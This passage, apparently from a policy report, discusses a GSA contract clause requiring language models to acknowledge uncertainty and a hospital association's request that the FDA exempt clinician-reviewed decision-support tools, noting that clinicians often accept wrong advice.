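Contracts can also limit what vendors owe. GSA's revised clause requires language models to acknowledge uncertainty where necessary, as part of a set of "unbiased AI principles". If a contractor breaks those principles and fails to fix the problem after written notice, GSA can end the contract and charge the contractor reasonable costs for shutting the system down. That provision does not cover harm caused by the system's wrong answers.

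The American Hospital Association wants the FDA to exempt tools that support clinical decisions when a clinician independently reviews the recommendations. It argues that hospitals often build such tools for a short period, sometimes only six months, and that monitoring rules would delay them. The tool's error rate matters less if clinicians check every recommendation against another source, but people in the experiments described earlier often accepted wrong advice. A hospital that relies on review should therefore measure how often the clinician and the tool are both wrong on the same case, which also requires cases with agreed answers.
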